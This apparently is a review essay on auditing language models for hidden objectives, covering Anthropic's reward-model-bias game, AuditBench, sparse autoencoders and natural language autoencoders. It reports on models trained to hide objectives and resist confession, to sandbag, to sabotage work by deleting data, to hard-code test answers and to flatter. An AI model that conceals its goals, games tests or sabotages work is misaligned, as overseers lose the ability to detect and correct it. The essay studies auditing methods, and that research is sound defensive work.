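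An auditor therefore looks for the model's odd habits and the objective that connects them, and wins by identifying the objective. The habits are unanticipated behaviours, and anyone who asks for enough recipes will notice the added chocolate. The objective is better described as an unidentified answer. AI safety researchers have long worried about models that exploit errors in their rewards, so a language model asked to list possible hidden objectives would probably include this one. The game can test whether a tool helps an auditor choose the right answer from familiar possibilities, but not whether it can find a concept that is new to humans.

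### What the 2025 autoencoder had already seen

Four human teams took part in Anthropic's audit, and three of them found the objective. This would be strong evidence for the tools they used, except that Anthropic trained one of those tools, an SAE, partly on the planted documents. SAEs tend to learn features for whatever is common in their training data, and these documents repeatedly described reward-model biases. This SAE was therefore much more likely to have a feature for the concept than one trained on ordinary text.

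Auditors of a real model might not have the documents that caused the problem, and if they did, they could search them directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating text. They also worry that SAEs will miss concepts that are rare in the data, or that a model pieces together from many documents, none of which states them outright. Anthropic has since said that interpretability tools helped auditors win the earlier games by leading them back to the training data.

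Attribution graphs have also been somewhat useful on this model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, they located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle layer, often saw such features at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and found none in later layers. The company had planted the objective and its researchers knew what they were looking for, so this seems to be explanation rather than discovery. It is unclear whether someone reading the graphs without that knowledge would have noticed anything, although other researchers later found the location useful.

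### A replication on an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and released it so that others could try their tools on it. In this field, a model organism is a model in which researchers have planted a flaw in order to study it. They used the same fictional documents but replaced the original's reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. The favoured answer in each pair exploited more of the biases.

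They trained the model on 46 biases and held out five, which makes 51, but they also say the documents describe 52. They don't explain the difference, but one bias, a penalty for answers that admit to flaws in training, had its own training stage. Counting it would give 52 biases, 47 of them trained, as in the original.

To check whether the model had learned an objective, the researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five held out from training and five included in it. A language model judged whether each reply exploited the bias. Preference training made the model exploit both groups more. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model only on the answers that exploited the most biases, it exploited the held-out biases less than before.

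A second check gave a weaker result. Sheshadri and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a reward-model preference it had never encountered, such as a liking for certain words. They then asked about a different article and measured how much more often the reply followed the new preference than when the preference belonged to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. In Anthropic's original model, this gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Llama model may therefore have learned something closer to a long list of biases than a general desire to please reward models, which makes the correct answer to the auditing game a little less certain.

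### Methods that read only the model's outputs

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool reads or changes the model's activations. If black-box tools can find the planted objective, there is little reason to train an SAE to find it.

Two black-box methods worked to some extent in the 2025 audit. Both sample text from the model outside its usual role as an assistant, where it may conceal less. One produced information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the other in 11.4%. An auditor can easily generate thousands of samples, so even the lower rate would be useful.

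On the Llama model, both methods worked before the training that taught it to conceal its objective, and both fell to nearly zero afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method 100 times at each stage. If the weaker method's true rate were still 1.2%, 100 samples would include no revealing answers about 30% of the time, so its failure isn't very informative. The stronger method did stop working, since the chance of drawing no revealing answers would be less than one in 100,000 if its true rate were still 11.4%. An automated system that held many conversations with the model to get it to confess also failed after this training, even when the researchers told the system what the biases were.

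These were failures to get the model to confess. The model still exploited biases in its ordinary replies, so someone who collected enough replies could have listed its strange habits and guessed at their cause, but could not have confirmed the guess by asking the model.

### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues then analyzed the model with an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted objective. Unlike the SAE in the 2025 audit, this one was not trained on the fictional documents. They ran the audited model on all the prompts from their preference data, summed each feature's activation at the token that opens the assistant's reply, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

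One feature, 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias. It was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added pointless decimal places, recommended films, urged the user to vote, or turned a comparison into a list of contrasts. These habits have nothing obvious in common. The feature was also active on the planted documents, both where they mentioned the Oxford study and where they described individual biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this to suggest that the model had learned a shared mechanism for the habits and had connected that mechanism to what it had read about reward models.

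It is less clear whether an auditor would have reached the same conclusion. In the original model, feature 30277 is polysemantic (it responds to several unrelated things), and it responds mostly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms and discussions of technology. It also responds to text about machine learning, which may be why training attached the habits to it. An automatic name based on the original model would probably have mentioned science or technology, and an auditor reading 20 names might well have passed over it. The researchers already knew the list of biases when they examined the passages that activated the feature. Because they did not run an auditing game, they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

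Even so, the result weakens one objection to SAEs. A dictionary trained on a version of the model that never saw the planted documents can contain a direction that the model later learned to use in a new way. To notice the new use, an auditor would have to check what the feature responds to in the audited model, because its old name may no longer apply. This would take longer than reading a list of names, but it is manageable for 20 features.

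### Features that separate concealing from confessing

An independent researcher followed up with the same SAE and the released data, which included 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that concealed the objective and one that confessed to it. The researcher passed each answer through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens, and tested whether each of the 65,536 features was more active on the concealing answers than on the confessing ones. With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold was about 0.00000076. Forty-three features passed. (In the published table, one of the five examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the threshold, so the exact count deserves some caution.)

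The two features the researcher described are fairly benign. One responds to stock phrases in which a chatbot describes itself as an AI language model with a helpful purpose, and the other responds to answers that praise the question and then change the subject. When the original Llama model read the same answers, the gap on the praise feature was about half as large, so much of the difference came from the wording of the answers rather than from anything the audited model had learned. Another feature showed a gap only in the audited model, so it is a better candidate for something training created. The differences disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the answer alone.

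The analysis needed pairs of answers already sorted into concealing and confessing. An auditor with these pairs would already know what the model was hiding, because the confessions state it. The auditor could also train a linear probe on the pairs or count words in them, and the researcher did not compare the features with either method. The 43 features may help explain how the model conceals something once the concealment is known, but they do not show that an SAE would have revealed it.

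### Auditors that can be run many times

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Anthropic addressed this in July 2025 with an investigator agent, a language model that uses a set of tools to audit another model. Every run starts from the same state, so researchers can compare how often the agent wins with and without a particular tool.

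The agent could talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to hypothesise that the target recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the target. Defenders of unsupervised tools have this sequence in mind, where a tool suggests a behaviour and an ordinary test confirms it. In this case, though, the finding was a single habit and not the hidden objective.

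Under realistic conditions, the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis and neglect the alternatives, so Anthropic also ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. This is close to the 43% chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds (1 − 0.87⁴). With ten independent runs, the chance would be 75%. Pooling can therefore raise the rate a lot without improving any single investigation, provided something can pick out the right report. The marker of an auditing game can do this because they know the objective, but a developer with ten conflicting reports from a real audit has to work out which one to believe.

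Anthropic found that the keys to winning were interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. The usefulness of the interpretability tools depended heavily on how Anthropic had trained them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the planted documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. This is probably the most damaging result for SAEs in the series of games, because auditors who don't know what is wrong with a model can't make sure that their SAE is trained on the relevant documents.

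The success rates may also be somewhat too high or too low. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, which could have inflated its score, although the company took steps to prevent this. The agent also had weaknesses that people don't have, such as losing track of its findings in a long investigation. A tool might therefore help the agent but not a human team, or the reverse.

A simpler agent from the same project relied on conversation alone. It held hundreds of conversations with a target in parallel, looking for anything worrying without being told which behaviour to look for, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. People then had to read the many transcripts it flagged. Those ten behaviours were different from the hidden objective, so the rate can't be compared with 13%, but it shows that conversation alone can find many planted behaviours when they are visible in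 the target's responses.

### Reading the objective from activations

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Claude 3.5 Haiku version of the game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a short text. They asked whether an auditor could find the objective without access to the training data used to plant it. An audit of a real model might have to do without such data, which could be very rare or might not exist as identifiable documents.

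The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that contained no planted documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, as the auditor, partly because it had no knowledge of the paper about the 2025 game. An auditor trained on that paper might have recognised the objective from a single recipe. The agents had different combinations of tools, and each run ended with a report. A report succeeded only if it established that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study or by citing internal evidence that the model represented its own behaviour as a case of such a bias.

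| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools | Won 12% to 15% of runs |
| Pretraining text, including the planted documents | Did well with search alone | No improvement |
| Pretraining text and all later training data | Did worse than with pretraining text alone | Won more often than without |

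The percentages in the first row come from Anthropic's plain-language account. They can't be compared directly with the 13% from 2025, because the auditing model and the software around it had changed. SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate in any of the three conditions. In the reports, SAEs supplied features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but never one for the idea of reward-model bias.

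In a typical successful run with only an NLA and conversation, the agent talked to the target until it did something odd, then applied the NLA to the tokens of the reply. Some of the resulting texts described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases, most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply. Agents with an NLA did not find significantly more of the habits than agents without one, so in this game the NLA helped by linking behaviours already found by other means to a shared cause.

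This is still the best evidence in these games that an unsupervised white-box tool can find something that simpler tools miss. An agent that could only talk to the target might well have guessed that reward errors were to blame, but it could not have shown that the target knew of them. This result depends partly on how the researchers defined winning. The target conceals its knowledge in conversation, so a rule that requires evidence of that knowledge favours tools that look inside the model or at its training data. The definition is reasonable, because an auditor who only guesses has not found much, but it explains why the other agents won so rarely.

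Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading instructions. They found that the ones Anthropic had used for the 2025 agents gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit that evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until an AI grader agreed with them, and applied the final version to every run. The clause applied equally to agents that used an SAE, but a text that states the connection to reward-model bias meets it more easily than a list of features does.

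### Where the NLA's answer came from

Both language models in the NLA began as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on the planted documents. The NLA's own training text did not contain the documents, but the verbalizer (the half that writes the descriptions) already had some knowledge of them. It could therefore, in principle, write about reward-model biases even when the activation it was given did not contain the idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as NLA training that draws out knowledge hidden in the model.

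Which of these happened may not matter much to an auditor, because either way the words came from the audited model, which had been concealing them. A developer auditing its own model could build an NLA in the same way. But the distinction does matter to anyone claiming that the model was using the idea while it wrote a particular reply.

One comparison suggests that the activations mattered. The researchers trained other NLAs on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the same model, and these often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Those NLAs started with the same knowledge of the documents, so if the verbalizer had only been repeating what it remembered, the choice of layer should have made little difference. The result also agrees with Lindsey and colleagues, who found that features for reward-model bias are absent from later layers.

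The choice of layer weakens this test. The agents were blind, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the benchmark's layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found the reward-model feature there. The NLAs they evaluated on three ordinary Claude models read a layer two-thirds of the way through. An auditor reading that depth here would have learned about individual habits, much as the SAE's users did, but probably not about the objective. Training NLAs at several layers could avoid the problem, but would take several times as much compute.

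Training an NLA takes considerable compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and larger models need more. Searching text takes far less compute, and it was enough when the agents could search only the pretraining text. They often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the fictional paper almost at once. When they could also search the data from later training, they did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and spent most of their searches on it. An NLA helped these agents, presumably by showing them what to search for.

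The successful searches began with a guess about reward models, which the agents could make without an interpretability tool because the idea is familiar. A planted objective that no auditor would think to search for would better test the claim that unsupervised tools supply concepts people have not thought of. It would also be harder for the NLA, which has to express what it finds in ordinary words.

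An agent with an NLA and no training data still failed in at least 85% of runs. Ten independent runs would include at least one correct report 72% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% without an NLA, but someone would still have to work out which report was correct. NLA texts sometimes contain invented details, so a striking phrase in one report is not enough evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which they found were more often true. Where the training data is available, a developer can also search it for the supposed cause. In this case, the planted documents would have quickly shown whether a report was correct.

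### Games with harmless models

In the games based on reward models, the agents were told to find the cause of the target's misalignment, so they knew it was misaligned. A real auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model is misaligned, and can wrongly accuse a harmless one. To measure how often that happens, a game needs to include harmless models.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless models with models that hide their abilities during tests, and the auditors could not reliably tell them apart. Linear probes showed some promise but also raised false alarms on harmless models. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were hiding their abilities.

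Auditors did better in a game that Anthropic ran in January 2026. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage work, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes to code, mostly when Anthropic's staff were using them. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Random guessing would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, so the audit checked that Anthropic's usual procedure catches simple cases, and it didn't test whether looking inside the models was necessary.

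## Audits compared across many planted behaviours

Each game so far tested its tools on only one or a few targets, so a tool could do well or badly because of a quirk of a single model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets and ran one investigator agent on them more than 11,000 times, changing only the tool it could use. Some of them had worked on the Llama replication of Anthropic's game, and *AuditBench* used the same base model and again used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from Goodfire.

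### Fifty-six targets and one investigator

Every target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every reply. Others depend on context. For example, some targets give only praise to people who work at Anthropic, and others favour Russian interests in conversations about policy.

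Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For half of the targets, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, so these models learned it from descriptions. At this stage many of the models would confess to the behaviour. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on 51%.

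They therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method trains the model on cleaned-up versions of conversations in which it had confessed. The stricter one, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), also uses the original confessions as examples of answers to avoid. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession, there are 56 targets.

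The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model judges that any of the ten describes the behaviour. Each set-up has 16 runs on every target.

*AuditBench* gives the agent ten guesses, which is generous. A commenter on the paper's forum version, who had talked to the researchers, gave this as one reason chat alone does so well, and added that the training against confession works for many behaviours but not at all for others. An agent can include flattery among its ten guesses on little evidence, and the nine wrong guesses don't lower its score. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the agent also can't accuse a harmless model. The success rates are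 therefore useful for ranking tools, but they don't measure how likely an agent's report is to be right.

### What each tool added

Three of the black-box tools get the target to write something other than a normal reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. With prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the reply and the target continues from there. The agent can call these tools one at a time or use a scaffolded version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent gets all the results together. A fourth black-box tool provides summaries of conversations that Petri, an existing auditing agent, has already held with the target.

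The white-box tools are SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and lists the words the model would then predict. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. One of its training tasks needs no hand-made labels, so it can learn from large and varied collections of text. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* compares this task to the self-supervised pretraining of large language models. Like a natural language autoencoder (NLA), an oracle turns activations into text, but it answers a user's question, and its text doesn't have to contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

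| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs across all 56 targets |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Five white-box tools, averaged | About 35% (calculated from the results by group) |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

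Only the scaffolded tools clearly beat chat. The white-box average conceals large differences between groups of targets.

| Targets (14 in each group) | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents, milder training against confession | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Trained on conversations, milder training | About 34% for both |
| Trained on documents, stricter training | 3.5 points lower |
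| Trained on conversations, stricter training | 3.8 points lower |

Steering towards honesty lowers the average in the first row because it scored 11 points below chat on those targets. The other four white-box tools average about 51%. SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group, so most of that gain came from activation oracles and from the other kind of steering, which pushes the target towards replies like those prefilling produces.

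Scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool, also had uneven results. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the targets trained on conversations, which is no better than chat did on the easier half of them. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool matches the way the document-trained groups learned their behaviour. A model that has read 40,000 documents about its own habits tends to write more of them when asked to continue a text. In the hardest group, whose targets were trained on conversations and with KTO, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

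### When sparse autoencoder features helped and when they did not

The SAE tool runs the target on 50 general prompts and collects the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discards features about grammar and formatting, and keeps only the tokens whose remaining features share a theme. One target, which was trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The tool returned features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, and the agent asked the target about AI policy until the bias showed. The agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and in 1 of 16 with chat alone.

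Here an SAE that was not trained on the planted documents pointed the agent to a subject it rarely found by itself. But two methods that don't need access to activations did so more reliably. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14 of 16.

The result may also be atypical. The target was one of 12 that the researchers had set aside for developing their tools, and they chose the SAE's filtering threshold by what worked best on those 12. They also picked this example out of 56 targets. A gap as wide as 8 against 1 would arise by luck less than 1% of the time for any single target, but the chance of seeing at least one such gap across 56 targets could be as high as one in three. Luck is probably not the explanation, though, because the features did point to the right subject.

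In another case, the agent didn't follow up on good evidence from the SAE. When this target can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a full solution. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the target was hard-coding its answers.

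User sampling, a black-box tool that has the target write the user's messages, produced the most impressive discovery. On the targets that praise only Anthropic's researchers, chat alone rarely worked and none of the white-box tools helped. With user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, a condition an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the target trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles probably failed because they read activations on 50 general prompts, where a model is unlikely to represent Anthropic's staff.

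### The gap between evidence and verdict

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output, taken separately, revealed it or at least pointed to the right area. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

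Part of the explanation is that agents often neglect or misuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. On the document-trained targets whose behaviours scaffolded text completion reliably reveals, agents with the unscaffolded version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often supplied words that the target would have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

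Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help the agent identify targets that defer to users even when the users are wrong, raising its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But for the animal welfare behaviour, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Steering towards honesty was worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults.

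The agent also has to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For targets that grow more enthusiastic over a conversation, the Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent still reported it as flattery. The SAE's programming feature concerned input formats, and the agent had to guess that this meant cheating on tests.

This last difficulty limits what we can learn from the test with the informed judge. Anyone who knows that a target hard-codes test answers will recognise a feature about input formats as a clue. The researchers who examined feature 30277 in the Llama replication had the same advantage, because they already had the list of biases. An auditor looking for something unknown doesn't, so the agent's own success rate is the better measure of discovery, though it depends on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to help less as agents improve, and a stronger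 model than Haiku 4.5 might well have followed up the programming feature.

### Prompting as the rival

None of the 13 set-ups included a trained linear probe. The omission is reasonable because an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has nothing to label, but it means AuditBench can't be used to tell whether SAEs are better than probes at any task. It compares white-box tools with ways of getting a model to reveal its behaviour. Steering towards honesty, which used the difference between activations for an honest and a dishonest answer, was the closest to a labelled method and came last.

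The test of SAEs was also narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues used only Goodfire's general-purpose SAE, at a single layer, with features that already had names. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not show up on 50 general prompts, however good the dictionary is. The agent could read the list of features but couldn't request the features for its own prompts, so it couldn't use the SAE to follow up a suspicion. The main results all come from one base model. The researchers left that model's existing quirks in place, so an agent might get no credit for reporting a real one.

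### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared black-box and white-box tools on a smaller task in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gives hints about a secret word. The second follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish. The third gives advice suited to a user of one sex while claiming not to know the user's sex.

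The auditor, a smaller language model, had to name the secret after a single exchange. Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for, so it had to answer a known question. When the secret was the user's sex, random guessing would be right half the time.

They gave the auditor either the words that the logit lens produced or the SAE's features. SAEs have many features that are active on almost any text, so the researchers ranked features by

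score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large text collection on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 13.8. One with an average of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5. This favours rare features, which are more likely to be about the secret.

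When the models were answering ordinary questions, both white-box tools usually improved the auditor's guesses. Applying the same tools to the original model, which had no secret, did not help except with the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came from what the models had learned. Words from the logit lens helped more than descriptions of SAE features, which were broader and varied in quality.

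Prefilling and user sampling did better still when the questions asked for the secret directly. They led the auditor to the answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's sex. The white-box tools helped less because, according to Cywiński and colleagues, a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations. For the hidden word, nearly every method failed on direct questions, because training had suppressed that particular English word. Asking for it in another language while prefilling the answer worked better.

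An earlier draft of the study reported much stronger white-box results for the hidden word. The researchers had trained that model only on material related to its secret, which biased its activations towards the secret all the time. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the white-box advantage shrank.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how common this problem is. They studied 33 models whose makers had trained them on narrow material, including false facts about baking and bad medical advice. The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each one, they ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through the model before and after the narrow training, and calculated

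δ = (activation after) − (activation before)

at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then averaged δ over all the samples.

Averaging makes even a small change visible if it is constant. Suppose that narrow training adds the same shift t to every activation, along with changes that vary from text to text. If the varying part is independent across samples, averaging 10,000 of them makes it 100 times smaller, while t stays the same size. When the researchers translated the averaged δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training material, even though the web text was unrelated to it. Adding δ back into the model while it wrote made its replies resemble the training data.

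An investigator agent built on GPT-5 received these results. It identified the broad subject of the training for 82% of the models before asking them anything, and for 91% after at most five interactions with them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 interactions. The agent with the activation differences also got most of the specific details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

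Overfitting is the likely cause. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing baking on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each activation that lies along δ with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training data worse. Two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better, so the constant shift had been hurting their predictions on that text. Adding ordinary text to the training data, even a tenth as much as the narrow material, weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well.

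Planted behaviours are easy to find, particularly with tools that read activations. Researchers usually plant one by training on a single subject as the last stage of training, and they often have the original model for comparison. Minder and colleagues could still read the trace of this narrow training when they compared the finished model with the version from before any chat training, so it stood out against everything the model had learned while becoming an assistant. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and a harmful tendency that arises by accident from large and varied training data would probably look more like that. *AuditBench* includes a related warning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that fine-tuning a model to plant a behaviour changes its weights in a geometrically concentrated way, so the strongest single direction in the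 change is enough to isolate the behaviour.

The two studies' findings are largely consistent. In AuditBench, white-box tools beat chat only on targets trained on documents, and only with the milder training against confession. The 40,000 documents used for each of the document-trained targets are all about PRISM-4 and its behaviour, while half of the conversations used for the other targets are ordinary. This difference in training data may explain the result, but so could other differences between the groups, including how readily the models confess.

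Prompting beat white-box tools, which is worse news for those tools if planted behaviours make them look better than they are. One commenter on *AuditBench* had expected white-box tools to come out ahead, because the researchers had trained the target models to resist questioning but not to resist inspection of their activations. The commenter called the result a meaningful reason to be less optimistic about interpretability for auditing. Another agreed, but argued that it mostly counts against current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals. I would give the first argument more weight when choosing a tool now, and the second more weight when deciding what to research.

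The 91% against 39% result appears to favour activation differences, but the baseline could only chat. It had no scaffolded text completion, which succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the AuditBench targets trained on documents. The models, agents and grading differ too much to compare the two results directly, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of activation differences would remain over a baseline with that tool.

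### Newer tools on the same targets

Labels can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small set of additional weights that makes any of the copies describe its behaviour when asked. When attached to a new model, the same weights make it report behaviours that weren't in the training set. The method needs a lot of labelled training data, as a probe does, but the auditor doesn't have to name the behaviour in advance.

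With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. Those comparison figures differ from AuditBench's current results, in which scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, so the lead may be very small. The adapter correctly described 50 of the 56 targets at least some of the time.

The adapter did less well at finding a cause. On the Llama replication of Anthropic's game, it got the model to report 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 for the unmodified model, but the model never said that it was trying to please reward models. An audit of a newly trained model also has to find behaviours that were there before anyone built the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours. The model reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when the team planted them after training the adapter,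 but in 8% and 10% when they were already in the model used to train it. Even the lower rates could help an auditor, who can ask many times, and the rate without the adapter was zero.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start instead from a suspected behaviour. They fine-tune a model on examples of it, but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. On seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, the method separated the planted models from the original most clearly when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change. The examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were replies that dismissed safety checks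 and argued for releasing powerful models quickly.

Like a probe, this method needs a candidate behaviour to test, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. It could still be useful after an SAE or user sampling has suggested a behaviour that the model does not show in conversation.

### A fault nobody planted

Some of AuditBench's target models also had a fault that Sheshadri and colleagues hadn't intended. They had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and flag any odd behaviour other than the planted one. One finding held up when they tried to reproduce it. In some replies, the target continued past the end of its answer, inventing the user's next message and sometimes replying to it. About a fifth of the transcripts they sampled had this fault, almost all from targets trained with KTO.

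The cause was a bug in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst-affected target, the share of replies flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. A language model revealed the problem by reading ordinary text, although nobody had suspected it or labelled examples of it.

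## Findings in models with no planted behaviour

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what auditors should find. Such an audit is easy to score, but it can't show a tool finding something nobody expected, unless the researchers make a mistake like the training-data bug in AuditBench. Evidence of unexpected findings has to come from ordinary models, where no one knows the answer in advance, and it consists of case reports, mostly by the companies that built the models.

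When weighing these reports, it helps to ask what the researchers suspected before they used the tool, which tool first revealed the finding, whether anyone checked it with a method that doesn't share the tool's weaknesses, and whether reading the model's outputs would have been enough. An interesting case can still be weak evidence that unsupervised tools find unknown concepts, for instance if researchers only used the tool to explain something that people had already noticed in a transcript.

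### Replies in the wrong language

Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One puzzle was why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the NLA's texts mentioned each language. The texts mentioned the language the model was about to use well before the model wrote a word of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

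The user's mention of vodka in the Russian transcript does not seem to explain the switch. The NLA texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Because the model treated such weak clues as reliable, the researchers guessed that its training had rewarded this, perhaps because somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

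The behaviour could be noticed without an NLA, but the NLA suggested its cause. The faulty training examples are a good check on that suggestion because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable, although retraining without them would better test whether they caused the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question they could have asked a supervised method to get the same observation. That seems right for probes but is less convincing for searches of the training data. An engineer who sees English questions answered in Russian could run a language detector over the training examples and list the mismatches. The list would include the faulty examples, along with harmless cases such as translation requests.

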